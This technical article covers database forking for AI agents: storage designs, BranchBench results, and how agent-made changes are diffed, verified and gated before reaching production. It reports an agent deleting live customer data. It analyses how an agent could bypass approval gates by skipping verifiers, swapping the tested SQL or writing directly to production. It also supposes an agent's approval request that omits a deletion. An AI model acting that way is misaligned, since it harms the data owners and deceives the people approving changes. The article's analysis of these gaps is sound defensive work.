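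Parallel work also needs more than a forked database. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that explores different schemas from a Python program. If the agent forks only the database, the program may keep using the old schema it holds in memory, and if it forks only the program, both copies write to the same database and their experiments mix. Their tool, Checkpoint-lite, saves the surrounding files and memory as well. In early tests it saved 1 GB of this data in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing method.

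Current databases can't support this kind of search on a large scale. The Columbia group's BranchBench repeatedly forks a database, changes the fork and evaluates the result, and none of the five systems tested completed it. In one 1,000-step search, Neon finished 3% because it limits how many branches can exist at once. DoltgreSQL, DoltHub's PostgreSQL-compatible database, finished 17% in two hours. These limits matter much less to the shop, because an agent comparing two definitions of gold needs only two forks.

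### What Neon's figures measure

The best-known usage figures come from Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases and sells branching. Liu and colleagues report that agents there created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans. They don't say how the figures were measured, over what period or from what sample. Two of them, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks, which owns Neon.

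It isn't clear whether the figures compare totals or averages per user. If they are totals, Neon may have had more agents than people creating branches. Neon sells to platforms whose agents build applications, and a platform can automatically create a branch for every task, so a default setting could produce a high count. If both ratios use the same baseline, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch as people did. They may have done so because they were careful to discard weak ideas, or because they kept breaking things.

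The figures show demand for forks, but they can't show that forks make agents safer because they don't measure harm. Testing that would require comparing similar tasks with and without forks and counting the damaging changes that reached production.

### From developers' copies to agents' workspaces

Human developers had database forks before agents did, from hosts such as Heroku. *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes a developer's setup that gives every preview of an application its own disposable database. Each takes about 300 milliseconds to create, and nine running at once used 454 MB of disk in total. The developer notes that Neon and postgres.ai already offer versions of the idea.

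Replit, whose agent builds applications for people who may not be programmers, adopted forks in a similar way. It released the underlying storage system in 2023, before it had an agent. In July 2025, after the agent deleted a customer's live data, Replit began to separate development and production databases, according to dig.watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. That December, Brewster and Chávez described in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* how Replit combines quick copies of a project's files with databases that it can fork and rewind. When a user goes back to an earlier version of the code, the development database can go back with it. Replit was still only planning to run agents in parallel simulations.

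Replit's arrangement differs somewhat from the fork the Columbia group has in mind. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read production data only through a read-only copy. When the user first publishes the app, Replit by default builds the production schema from the development schema, as *Create production database when publishing* explains. It copies the development data only if the user chooses to.

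Changes therefore go first to the development database, which may contain little more than test accounts and sample records. This protects live customers, but it is a weaker test than running the change on a copy of production. The shop's deletion might remove three test accounts in the development database, and nobody would learn that it would affect 600,000 people.

Tiger Data, Xata and Neon now sell forks for agents too. In *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, Freedman argues that the two companies independently found forkable state to be essential for agents' experiments. Both companies offer it, so their agreement is weak evidence that customers need it. *What's new with the Neon backend* (Soto, 2026) lists file storage among Neon's recent products, and Neon advertises that this storage can be branched like its databases.

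On 2 December 2026, AWS released a preview of branching for Aurora PostgreSQL, its version of PostgreSQL. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adapts its Aurora database to the demands of AI agents* that a branch takes about a minute to create and that each cluster can have 50 by default. Each branch has its own computing power, which drops to zero when the branch is idle, and AWS deletes the branch when it expires. Agents can create branches themselves through AWS's tool server. Ganapathy Krishnamoorthy, who runs AWS's database services, told Gillin that agents already copy the code for each attempt and need an equally quick and cheap copy of the database.

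Branches inherit the parent's users and roles, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL Launches Database Branch Creation Feature (Preview)* (2026). If passwords carry over too, an agent with a login for the branch also has one for production, and only the server address and the network rules keep it out. Branches also inherit data masking, which hides sensitive values from chosen users. But masking doesn't make the data anonymous, 李 warns in *亚马逊云科技推出Aurora PostgreSQL 分支，重塑开发测试效率的新利器* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT168. A role that can read customers' addresses on production can also read them on the branch, so the shop should check what the agent can see before the agent starts work.

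A branch lasts between one hour and 90 days and has no automatic backups. 李 advises teams to attach the migration's version and test results to the pull request, since the branch may be gone by the time somebody investigates a fault. Nothing written to a branch is copied back to its parent, so even if the shop's agent gets the loyalty tiers right on an Aurora branch, somebody still has to decide whether to run the migration on production.

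## How a database is forked without copying it, and what that costs

A full copy of the shop's 500 GB database would take about an hour and use another 500 GB of disk. Aurora makes a branch in about a minute, and some systems take less than a second, because copy-on-write duplicates almost no data at first.

### Pages and pointers

PostgreSQL stores its data in pages of 8 KB, so the shop's database fills about 61 million of them. A new fork is little more than a set of pointers to the parent's pages. If the agent looks up an order on the fork, the system follows a pointer and reads the shared page. If the agent changes a row, the system writes the altered page to a new place and redirects the fork's pointer there, while the parent's pointer still leads to the old page. When a shopper changes something in production, the parent gets the new page and the fork keeps the old one, so drift also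 uses up space.

Adding an empty loyalty tier column to the fork takes almost no space, because PostgreSQL only has to record that the column exists. Filling it in changes the row of each of the 2 million customers. At 200 bytes a row, about 40 customers fit on a page, so the table fills some 50,000 pages, or 400 MB. The backfill alters all of those pages and needs about as many new ones, because PostgreSQL keeps the old version of each row and writes the new one separately, usually on another page. The fork therefore grows by about 800 MB, plus some new index entries, which is still less than 0.2% of the database.

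Deleting rows also makes a fork bigger, because PostgreSQL marks each deleted row on its page. If the 600,000 inactive customers are spread evenly through the table, nearly every page holds at least one, so deleting them changes almost all 50,000 pages. This adds about 400 MB to the fork, not counting the orders deleted with them.

Some systems share data in blocks larger than PostgreSQL's pages. Correcting one email address in a 200-byte row forces a system with 64 KB blocks to copy the whole block.

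### Where each system does the sharing

Tiger Data and Xata put copy-on-write underneath an unmodified PostgreSQL. The database server uses what looks like an ordinary disk, and a storage system behind it keeps an index of blocks for each fork. The storage system uses the fork's index to find the blocks it reads, and it writes each changed block to a new place. Because it handles blocks and not rows, it processes a deletion like any other write.

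The index is quick to make, but each fork also needs its own running PostgreSQL server, which takes longer to start. Sarbu (2026), in *Xata is joining ClickHouse*, claims that Xata creates a branch in about 3 seconds, even for a database of several terabytes, and that the branch runs on a different physical machine from its parent. Stratton, Beste and Hein (2025), of Tiger Data, say in *Fork First* that the company's forks take seconds or minutes. Its users can fork the current state, which is slower on a busy database, or the latest snapshot, which may be an hour old, so the shop's fork could start 2,400 orders behind production.

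Neon shares the write-ahead log instead. The server that runs queries sends its log to separate storage machines, which replay it to build pages. A fork is a marked position in that log, after which the fork and its parent keep separate logs. Writing or deleting data in the fork adds records only to the fork's log. Reads are fast if the page is already in memory. If it isn't, a storage machine may have to rebuild it from a chain of log records and send it over the network. Neon must also keep old records for as long as any fork depends on them, so a forgotten fork can keep storage from being freed.

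DoltHub wrote its own storage engine for its databases, Dolt and DoltgreSQL. The engine divides each table into chunks and identifies each chunk by its hash, a short value computed from its contents. The chunks form a tree with a single root, and each parent chunk lists the hashes of the chunks below it. A fork is a new name for an existing root, so creating one takes almost no time.

A read starts at the root and works down to the row. Changing a row changes the hash of its chunk, so the engine writes a new version of each chunk on the path up to the root and shares the rest with the old version. A deletion works the same way, except that the new chunk omits the row, and the old chunks remain as history. Identical chunks have identical hashes, so the engine can compare two forks without reading the parts they share, which also helps with merging.

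PostgreSQL 18 can by itself make copies that take little extra disk space if the file system supports them, as APFS does on a Mac and Btrfs does on Linux. An administrator sets `file_copy_method` to `clone` and then creates a database from an existing one with the `FILE_COPY` strategy, because the default strategy ignores the setting (Paagman, 2026, *A database per git worktree that barely uses any disk space*). The new database initially shares the original's blocks on disk. Reads, writes and deletions then work much as they do at Tiger Data and Xata, except that the file system manages the shared blocks.

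However, PostgreSQL won't copy a database while anything else is connected to it. The shop's website is always connected, so the shop would have to take it offline to fork production this way. Paagman avoids this by cloning from a spare, anonymised copy that nothing else uses. If the shop rebuilt such a copy every night, a fork could be missing up to 57,600 orders. The clone also has to run on the same PostgreSQL server as its source, so the spare copy should be on a different machine from production, where an agent's heavy query can't slow down the checkout.

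### Forks made of row versions

Several newer designs share individual rows or groups of rows. In *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026), a preview of a database that runs inside a web browser, a fork is just a timestamp. The database already keeps dated versions of every row for its transactions, so a fork can read the versions from before its timestamp and add its own.

In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built forks into MatrixOne, a database made by the company that employs most of them. MatrixOne never alters stored data. An update adds new data, and a deletion adds a mark that hides the old row. Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and added about 300 KB of metadata, while copying its rows took almost two minutes and used 34 GB of storage.

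*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from MIT that adds forks to databases that don't have them. The system gives every fork a range of numbers and labels each row version with the range in which it is visible. Suppose the shop's main database has the range 0 to 100 and a fork gets 50 to 100. At first, one version of each customer covers the whole range, so both databases read it. When the agent marks a customer as gold on the fork, Chronos limits the old version to the numbers below 50 and adds a gold version for 50 to 100. If the agent deletes the customer instead, Chronos adds a deletion marker for the fork's range. Chronos also adds a condition to every query to select the right versions. This made PostgreSQL 1.18 to 1.75 times slower in the MIT tests.

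Chronos can also fork files and search indexes together with the database, which helps with the mismatch that arises when an agent forks only one of them. But it can't yet make the database enforce integrity constraints, such as the foreign key between the shop's customers and orders, which is a serious gap for checking migrations. Deleting customers on a Chronos fork probably wouldn't delete their orders, so the agent would see no harm from a command that destroys records in production. All queries to the forked tables must also go through Chronos, so a shop couldn't simply attach it to a database that its website uses directly.

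### What BranchBench measured

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University, is the most detailed comparison of these systems. It tested Neon, Tiger Data, Xata, DoltgreSQL and two setups of PostgreSQL 18, one using file cloning and the other using transactions and savepoints. A program, rather than a language model, ran prepared SQL in the pattern the researchers expect from agents, sometimes deleting a fork after judging the result.

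Each of the five workloads had a two-hour limit. The software development workload resembles the shop's job, since it adds a loyalty tier column to a customer table, backfills it and counts the customers in each tier. The paper's example shows why an agent might fork a fork. The agent adds the column on one fork and runs the backfill on a second fork made from the first. When almost everyone ends up in the lowest tier, the agent makes another fork from the first one, which has the column but no tiers, to try new thresholds.

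In failure reproduction, the program looks for the past transaction that caused an error. It replays half the transactions on a fork, checks for the error and keeps halving the set of suspects, so about ten forks are enough to search 1,000 transactions. Data cleaning tries different repairs, such as replacing missing balances with zero or deleting those rows. The tree search assigns orders to warehouses one at a time and explores the most promising plans further, up to 25 forks deep. In the simulation, 1,000 workers each create a fork at the same time, apply 50 changes, run a query and delete the fork.

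No system finished all five. The table gives the number of steps, each with its own fork, that the two most capable systems completed within two hours:

| Workload | Steps required | Neon | DoltgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

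Tiger Data finished only failure reproduction, and Xata finished nothing, partly because it disabled the researchers' access during the tests. Both took so much longer than the others to create forks that the researchers left them out of the later experiments. The two PostgreSQL versions, cloning and savepoints, each finished failure reproduction and the simulation. Cloning failed the other tests because the workers were still connected to the databases they needed to copy. Savepoints failed them because a transaction can't keep several alternatives open at once.

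Neon stopped early because it allowed only 20 live branches, each with its own computing power. It got further in the simulation, where workers delete their forks as they finish. DoltgreSQL had no such limit, but its reads became slow.

To compare speeds, Ang and colleagues ran a smaller version that both systems could finish. Neon took up to 25 times longer than DoltgreSQL to create a fork and up to 1,500 times longer to switch to another one. DoltgreSQL was between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon at range reads, which fetch many neighbouring rows, and joins, which combine tables, but it was faster at looking up a single row.

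Some of this gap comes from how the researchers ran the systems. They couldn't get Neon's open-source version to work reliably, so they used its hosted service, where every request crosses a network, and ran DoltgreSQL on their own server. In the workshop version of *BranchBench*, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled comparison but argue that it still shows where each system spends its time. That seems fair for Neon, which has to start a server for every branch, but the exact multiples are less trustworthy.

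The storage results are even less certain, because Neon starts reporting storage 15 minutes into a run and then updates the figure once an hour, so it may have missed forks that were created and deleted in between. In software development, Neon used 4.0 GB, about 43 times as much as DoltgreSQL's 93 MB, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. The researchers attribute this to backfills, which leave fewer pages for forks to share, as with the shop's 50,000. In failure reproduction, Neon reported no extra storage, while DoltgreSQL used 64 MB because it keeps the history of deleted forks. DoltgreSQL also used more in data cleaning, where it writes a new column's default value into every row, while PostgreSQL records the value only once.

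BranchBench also tests a small database. When DoltHub recreated it, the orders table held 150,000 rows, fewer than the number of orders the shop receives in three days. The benchmark measures many forks of this database with no customers using it, whereas the shop needs one fork of a large database that is taking orders.

### How the results have changed since

The Columbia group ran its experiments in March 2026, and some of the results are already out of date. DoltHub responded first, in its introduction to the benchmark (DoltHub, 2026). The company accepts that there is "no good excuse" for a query that takes 4,000 times as long as on Neon, but says most of its slower queries take two to five times as long. It also objects that the benchmark compares forks over separate connections, although Dolt can query several branches in a single command. Ang and colleagues don't list any system as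 able to do this.

DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) then explained why two of the queries were slow. One fetched about 100 neighbouring orders and took 1,032 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 on PostgreSQL. DoltgreSQL wasn't using the table's index for this kind of condition, so it read all 150,000 rows. After a fix, the query took 1.58 milliseconds. The other, from the simulation, was 206 times slower than on PostgreSQL because DoltgreSQL used an inefficient method to join two tables. DoltHub reduced that to 18 times slower.

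Ang and colleagues attributed BranchBench's best-known result, the slow reads, to DoltgreSQL's tree, which they thought took longer to search as forks and changes accumulated. But reading a whole table to find 100 rows would be slow even without forks. BranchBench's smaller tests also found that a single busy fork was no slower when many idle ones existed. The 4,000-fold slowdown is therefore due more to a young database's query planner than to its method of forking, though forking may still slow reads, since DoltHub couldn't remove the whole gap in the second query.

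DoltgreSQL has also become faster overall. By its vendor's own measurements (DoltHub, 2026), version 1.0, released in August, is on average 2.6 times slower than PostgreSQL on a set of standard tests, down from 4.4 times. It is still about three times slower on most of the write tests.

In September, Zhou and colleagues reran BranchBench, and two systems finished all five workloads within the limit: Chronos, and ordinary PostgreSQL with a separate copy-on-write clone for each fork on the Btrfs file system. Cloning had failed three of the workloads at Columbia, so the problem there was probably how connections were handled, not copy-on-write itself. Chronos was 16.7 times faster than the clones on the tree search and 6 times faster than DoltgreSQL. At 128 forks, it created new ones almost 1,000 times faster than cloning did. But the clones sometimes ran queries faster than Chronos, because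 they are plain PostgreSQL databases with no extra work added to each query.

Neon again finished only failure reproduction, this time because of its 25-branch limit. The limit looks more commercial than technical. DAP Lab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a blog post from the Columbia group, notes that Neon describes the cap as a soft limit, and according to a competitor's price list, Neon charges for additional branches.

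Gou and colleagues also report that, on a database of about 47 million rows, MatrixOne was between 8 and 19 times faster than Dolt on four of the workloads. They ran these with five agents taking 20 steps each, so their tree search was a tenth of the original size. MatrixOne finished the simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish in two hours. With ten times as much data, the simulation took only 600 seconds, but failure reproduction took 13.5 times longer because it rewrites an entire table, and fast forking doesn't speed up a large backfill.

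By September, at least one system could complete BranchBench. But the developers of Chronos and MatrixOne were testing their own systems, and neither test covered Tiger Data or Xata. Sarbu's figure of 3 seconds, published in November, is still only the company's claim.

### One fork or thousands

DAP Lab expects future agents to make thousands of branches, whereas a person testing a migration makes one. The argument for thousands is that agents will use search, which involves trying many alternatives. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment in which tree search raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. The gain is large, but the starting rate was low and the tasks weren't mainly about databases. DAP Lab also concedes that production workloads don't yet put much strain on these systems.

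Most of BranchBench's results hardly matter for one careful migration. The shop makes a fork, connects to it once and runs a backfill that may take several minutes, so it makes little difference whether creating the fork takes a few milliseconds or a minute. A limit of 20 branches is plenty, even if the agent has to start again a few times.

The money involved is small too. Xata's *A Neon alternative for branching at scale* lists storage at $0.28 per GB a month and a small server at about 5 cents an hour. Storing the fork's extra 800 MB for a month would cost 22 cents, and storing even a full copy of the database for an hour would cost only about 19 cents. Copy-on-write therefore mostly saves the shop time, unless it keeps its forks for weeks.

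If a search uses 1,000 forks, each fork runs the whole backfill and none is deleted, their differences add up to 800 GB, more than the original database. Running a small server for each fork would cost about $48 an hour. Creating 1,000 Aurora branches one after another, at a minute each, would take almost 17 hours, and Aurora allows only 50 at a time by default. Systems that run all forks on one server avoid the start-up time, but the forks have to share its resources. In Columbia's tests, DoltgreSQL's total read speed stopped rising at four busy branches, while Neon's kept rising until it hit the limit.

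Vendors' price comparisons are a poor guide to these costs. Xata calculates that 1,250 ten-minute branches would cost 62% less with Xata than with Neon. It assumes that each branch is active 75% of the time, so it counts only seven and a half minutes of computing per branch, but it includes Neon's full monthly fee of $1.50 for every branch above 25. That fee makes up $1,837.50 of Neon's estimated $2,221.88. If Neon charges only for the time a branch exists, nearly all of the fee disappears and Neon is cheaper in Xata's example.

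Where the production database already runs matters more to the shop, because a fork avoids copying only if its parent is on the same storage system. According to Xata, a company has to run production on Neon to fork it there, whereas Xata can work from a copy of a database hosted elsewhere. But someone first has to copy all 500 GB and keep the copy up to date.

The fork should also behave like production, so for the loyalty tier, a slow fork of the real database is more useful than 1,000 fast forks of a different one. If the shop runs PostgreSQL, a fork of the same PostgreSQL version will apply the same foreign keys and delete the same orders. A DoltgreSQL copy has a different storage engine and query planner, so its backfill time would be a poor guide to how long the backfill takes in production.

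## How changes are captured, checked and promoted

When the agent finishes its work on a fork, nothing is different for the shop's customers. Somebody still has to find out what the agent did, check and approve it, and apply it to a production database that has changed since the fork was made.

### Recording the change

Suppose the agent has given every customer a loyalty tier on the fork and submits a short script of the essential commands. If the agent filled in missing spending figures for the 300,000 imported customers by hand and forgot to include that step, the fork would look right, but the script would leave those customers without a tier. The shop can catch this by making a second fork, running only the script there and comparing the two forks.

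A schema diff compares the table definitions. Neon gives agents a tool for this, `compare_database_schema`, which prints the differences as text. For the loyalty tier, the result would look something like this:

```
 CREATE TABLE public.customers (
     id integer NOT NULL,
-    spent_last_year numeric
+    spent_last_year numeric,
+    loyalty_tier text
 );
```

The spending column appears twice only because its line gained a comma. A schema diff is quick to read, but it contains no rows, so it would look the same if the agent had made every customer gold or deleted 600,000 of them. It also shows a renamed column as one column removed and another added, so a script written from the diff could drop the old column along with its data. Neon instructs the agent to write a migration from the diff, so somebody should check any column that seems to disappear.

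A row diff lists each changed row with its old and new values. An entry in DoltHub's *Three-way Merge in a SQL Database Examples* (2024) shows a first name changing from Tim to Timothy and labels the row as modified. For the shop's backfill, the list would have 2 million entries, which nobody will read. A count for each table is more useful. If the agent had deleted the inactive customers, it might look like this:

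| Table | Rows added | Rows changed | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 0 | 1,400,000 | 600,000 |
| orders | 0 | 0 | 3,100,000 |

The last line shows the cascade, which PostgreSQL's count of deleted rows did not include. A comparison reveals it only if someone includes the orders table. *Stop Letting Agents Write Directly to Production* (Fan, 2026) describes a `DIFF TABLE` command in OceanBase's seekdb database that compares two tables row by row. An agent that ran it only on the customers table would miss the lost orders.

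The shop also has to compare the fork with production as it stood when the fork was made. After an hour, production has 2,400 orders that the fork lacks, and a comparison with current production would list them as if the agent had deleted them.

PostgreSQL can use logical decoding to produce a list of row changes from its write-ahead log. By default, a deleted row appears in that list only as its primary key, the value that identifies it, and schema changes don't appear at all.

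### Checking the result

An invariant is a condition that must hold however the change turns out. For the loyalty tier, the shop could start with the rules that no customer or order may disappear and that every tier must be valid:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM customers;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
SELECT count(*) FROM customers
  WHERE loyalty_tier IS NULL
     OR loyalty_tier NOT IN ('gold', 'silver', 'bronze');
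```

No shoppers use the fork, so the first two numbers should match their values from when the fork was created. The last should be zero. Without the `IS NULL` condition, the query would skip the imported customers.

These checks would still miss the agent's use of `>` instead of `>=`, since silver is a valid tier. Catching that mistake takes a query for customers who spent $1,000 or more and aren't gold. Ideally, somebody other than the agent writes the query from the original request, because an agent that misread the threshold once will probably misread it again.

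The shop can enforce some invariants permanently by adding them to the schema. A constraint on the tier column would also reject invalid tiers from any future program. But checking that no customer has disappeared requires comparing the data at two moments, so that rule has to be a test.

Researchers at Bauplan, which sells a data analysis platform, have built a gate around such checks. They took the idea from proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. In that scheme, the recipient of a program states a safety rule, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient's computer checks the proof, so the recipient needn't trust the sender. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025), the agent takes the sender's role. The owner of the data writes a verifier, a function that examines a branch, and the agent's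 work can reach production only if the verifier returns true.

The researchers tried this on a data pipeline, a series of programs that build tables from other tables. They broke the pipeline by simulating a mismatch between two Python libraries, then asked agents to repair it. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, made branches for debugging and ran its repair there. Success varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini failed, but production was unharmed. The demonstration didn't include success rates, so it shows that the design can work but not how often.

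The word "proof" is too strong here, because Necula and Lee's proofs cover everything a program might do, while a verifier checks the data on one branch only for problems its author thought of. If the shop's verifier checked only for valid tiers, it would approve a database with 600,000 customers missing. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that their verifiers are more about business context than formal properties, and they claim only that agents will push no more silent bugs than people do.

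### Who can open the gate

A check protects production only if the agent can't skip it. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Bauplan's version control for data, includes a sample script that runs a pipeline on a branch and merges the branch if the verification passes. An agent that writes its own script and has permission to merge could leave out that condition. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the engineer registers the verifier with the platform, the platform runs it, and the engineer then reviews the branch before the merge. If the agent also has no permission to merge, it can't put its work into production on its own.

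Gnomon, an extension that adds branches to PostgreSQL, enforces its promotion limits inside the database. According to Gnomon's *Git for Postgres data, built for agents*, one command gives an agent a database role and a branch, and PostgreSQL refuses the agent access to anything else, including the main database. An administrator can let the agent merge within limits, such as a maximum of 20 rows, a list of permitted tables and a requirement that every check passes. These are the vendor's own claims, but the design is sound because the limits hold whatever the agent does.

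A limit of 20 rows would let the shop's agent correct an email address but leave the loyalty backfill to a person. The list of permitted tables matters more, though, because a small change can still be important. If the shop keeps its sales tax rate in a single row, changing that row could put the wrong price on every order.

Neon's tool server relies mostly on instructions to the agent to gate migrations. The agent calls `prepare_database_migration`, which creates a temporary branch and runs the migration there. In the tool's description, Neon tells the agent to test the result and ask for confirmation before calling `complete_database_migration`, which runs the SQL on the parent branch and deletes the temporary branch.

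Neon's published account of the server describes nothing that makes the agent wait for the user's answer. Neon's *Vercel Migration Diary* lists seven inputs for the complete tool: the migration's ID, its SQL, the database, the project, the temporary branch, the parent branch and a setting called `applyChanges`. The agent supplies all seven, and none is evidence that a user agreed. An older description of the tool included an instruction to use it when the user confirms the migration. The newer wording in RNWY's *Neon*, an entry in a directory of tool servers, omits that instruction, although the prepare tool's description still calls for confirmation.

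The agent can also change the SQL between the test and the promotion. Neon's server used to keep the prepared migration in memory, and the agent sent back only its ID. That stopped working when Neon moved to a hosting service that may handle each request on a different machine, so the agent now keeps the SQL in its conversation and sends it back. Neon tells the agent to return exactly the same SQL, but the server keeps no record of it, according to *CLAUDE.md*, Neon's guide to the code. An agent could therefore test one script and run another, perhaps by accident while retyping a long one. Neon could prevent this without storing anything if the prepare tool added a cryptographic signature to the SQL and the complete tool checked that signature.

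The agent can change production without using the migration tools, because Neon's `run_sql` can write to it directly. Unless the user sets a different role, `run_sql` writes as the database's owner.

Even an agent that asks for approval may give the user little information for judging the change. Neon instructs agents to leave SQL statements, data types and constraints out of the request. In one of Neon's sample sessions, the agent lists the migration's ID, the branch and the result, "Success", and the user replies "yeah do it". The shop's agent could follow these instructions and report that it had added a loyalty tier without mentioning the deletion.

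So the program that runs the agent has to block unwanted calls. Neon marks which tools can cause irreversible changes, but only as a hint, and a program such as Claude Code decides whether to ask the user before a call. Neon advises users to review and authorise every action, and recommends against using the tool server in production. Anthropic's *Neon*, the page where Claude users can connect the server, also advises them to review actions, but it lists the "complete" tool as available.

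Neon enforces some limits, but they aren't designed to separate a fork from its parent. Read-only mode removes both migration tools, which stops the agent from testing a migration as well as applying one. An administrator can also restrict the agent's SQL to a fixed PostgreSQL role, so that the database checks every command against that role's rights. But a role that can't alter the customers table in production normally can't alter it on a new fork either, because the fork starts with the same permissions. Confining the agent to one project doesn't help, since a branch belongs to the same project as its parent.

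The shop could build a stronger gate by giving the agent a login that works only on the fork. The agent submits its script as a file, and a deployment system with its own login runs exactly the file that a person approved. Any edit to the file should cancel the approval. Gnomon advertises approvals that become invalid for similar reasons. This setup doesn't ensure that the person reads the file carefully.

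### Running the script again

Neon's complete tool promotes a change by replaying its script on production. The workflow in Xata's *Closing the loop* leads to the same method. The agent connects to a database branch created for its pull request, and human developers can work on the same pull request. The pull request contains the code but not the branch's rows, so a migration would reach production as a script.

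The main advantage of replay is that it uses current data. For example, a customer named Ana had spent $980 when the shop made the fork, and the agent gave her silver there. She spent another $60 before the promotion, bringing her total to $1,040, so the script correctly gave her gold when it ran on production.

The approved row counts are therefore only a forecast. If the fork had 41,200 gold customers and production ends up with 41,230, the difference is probably new purchases. If production ends up with 600,000, something is wrong. The shop can put a check inside the transaction so that the change takes effect only if it passes:

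```
BEGIN;
-- the approved script goes here
DO $$
BEGIN
  IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM customers
             WHERE loyalty_tier IS NULL) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'some customers have no tier';
  END IF;
END $$;
COMMIT;
```

If any customer has no tier, the check raises an error and PostgreSQL rolls back the whole transaction. This works for small changes. In a backfill that runs in batches, a check at the end can detect a problem but can't roll back the batches already committed.

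Scripts also need to be safe to run again, in case the first run stops halfway. Neon tells agents to use conditions such as `IF NOT EXISTS` where possible. Setting Ana's tier to gold twice does no harm, but rerunning a half-finished script that gives every customer 100 loyalty points would give some of them 200.

Some work can't be replayed usefully. If an agent reads 5,000 product descriptions and writes a category for each, a new run might categorise some products differently from the results a colleague approved. The shop could turn the approved results into a script with 5,000 updates, but a merge is better because the script would overwrite any category that staff had corrected in the meantime.

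### Merging row by row

A three-way merge compares the fork, the parent and their common starting point. The starting point shows which side made each change. Without it, the shop couldn't tell whether a row that exists only in production is a new order or one that the agent deleted.

In a merge, Dolt matches rows by primary key. If only one side changed a row, Dolt keeps that change. If both sides did, it compares the row cell by cell and combines changes to different cells, as described in DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020). If both sides give the same cell different values, there is a conflict, according to the DoltgreSQL documentation page *Conflicts*. Dolt then leaves the user to resolve it.

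Suppose the agent also tidied the email addresses on the fork by converting them to lower case, while Ana changed hers on the website. Her row would merge like this:

| Version | Email | Spent last year | Loyalty tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ana@example.com | $980 | none |
| Fork | ana@example.com | $980 | silver |
| Production | ana.b@example.com | $1,040 | none |
| Merged | conflict | $1,040 | silver |

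The merge reports the email conflict, and somebody can easily settle it in favour of Ana's new address. It gives no warning of a more serious mistake. Ana's spending changed only in production and her tier changed only in the fork, so the merge keeps both changes and leaves her at silver, even though she has spent enough for gold.

In an hour, up to 2,400 customers could place orders and change their spending this way. The backfill changed every customer's row, so a system that compared whole rows would report a conflict for each of these customers, while Dolt, which compares individual cells, would report none. That saves a lot of work, but if 50 of those customers crossed a threshold, their tiers would be wrong and no conflict would be reported. For the loyalty tier, the shop should merge only the new column and then compute the tiers on production, which amounts to replaying the script.

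Gnomon says it can also merge changes according to the type of data, for example by adding up changes to a counter. If Ana had 100 loyalty points, and the agent added 50 on the fork while a purchase added 20 in production, the merge would set her balance to 170 instead of reporting a conflict. This is right if she earned both the 50 and the 20. It would be wrong if the agent had been correcting her balance to 150, so somebody has to know whether a change is meant to add points or set a new total.

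Other rules span several rows. Suppose the shop later creates a platinum tier limited to 1,000 customers, and 995 are in it. The agent promotes five customers on a fork while a colleague promotes five others in production. Each database now has 1,000 platinum customers and passes its checks. The changes affect ten different rows, so the merge finds no conflict and leaves 1,005 platinum customers.

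Only a check on the merged data can catch this. The shop could bring production's recent changes into the fork, run the checks there and then promote the result. If production changes again during the checks, the shop has to repeat the checks or briefly block new writes.

Databases can detect some broken rules. If the agent deletes an inactive customer on the fork and that customer places an order in production, a merge could leave an order with no customer. A foreign key lets the database report this as an error. DoltHub's *Data Merge is Different* (2023) lists such links between tables, along with schema changes, among the differences between merging data and merging text. Schemas can also conflict, for example if a developer adds `loyalty_tier` as a number in production while the agent adds it as text. DoltHub's *Three-Way Merges in Dolt* (2023) covers schema conflicts.

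Matching by primary key causes another problem when both sides add rows. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, the agent's first test order on the fork will probably have the same number as the next real order. The merge would treat two unrelated orders as versions of one row.

BranchBench's table and text appear inconsistent about which of the tested systems can merge. Documentation resolves this for two of them: DoltgreSQL merges both rows and schemas, while Neon's tool server has no operation for merging rows. Neon says its tool for completing a migration "merges changes from the temporary migration branch", which may explain some of the confusion, but according to the tool's own description, it reruns the SQL.

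### Switching a pointer

GitLake publishes changes by switching pointers. It works with a lakehouse, a collection of tables for analysis stored as files in the cloud. These files never change, so every update creates a new version of a table. A GitLake commit records which table versions belong together, and a branch points to a commit. To merge a branch, GitLake updates these records without moving any rows, and readers see all the new table versions at the same time.

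Suppose a nightly job rebuilds the shop's sales table and then a revenue report based on it. If the job fails halfway, managers might see new sales next to old revenue. GitLake prevents this common pipeline problem by running the job on a temporary branch and merging the branch only if every step succeeds, so a failed run leaves the published tables unchanged.

Switching the shop's live database to the fork would lose Ana's $60 order and the other 2,400 or so that arrived after the fork was made. To avoid that, the shop would have to stop taking orders while the agent worked or copy the new orders to the fork before the switch. Switching to a fork suits tables that nobody else is writing to, such as the revenue report.

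Sheng and colleagues, some of whom work at Bauplan, report that GitLake has run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches. Even when customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them are ready within about 80 milliseconds. About one merge attempt in 10,000 hits a conflict. These figures come from the company's own records, and the paper gives little detail about how they were counted.

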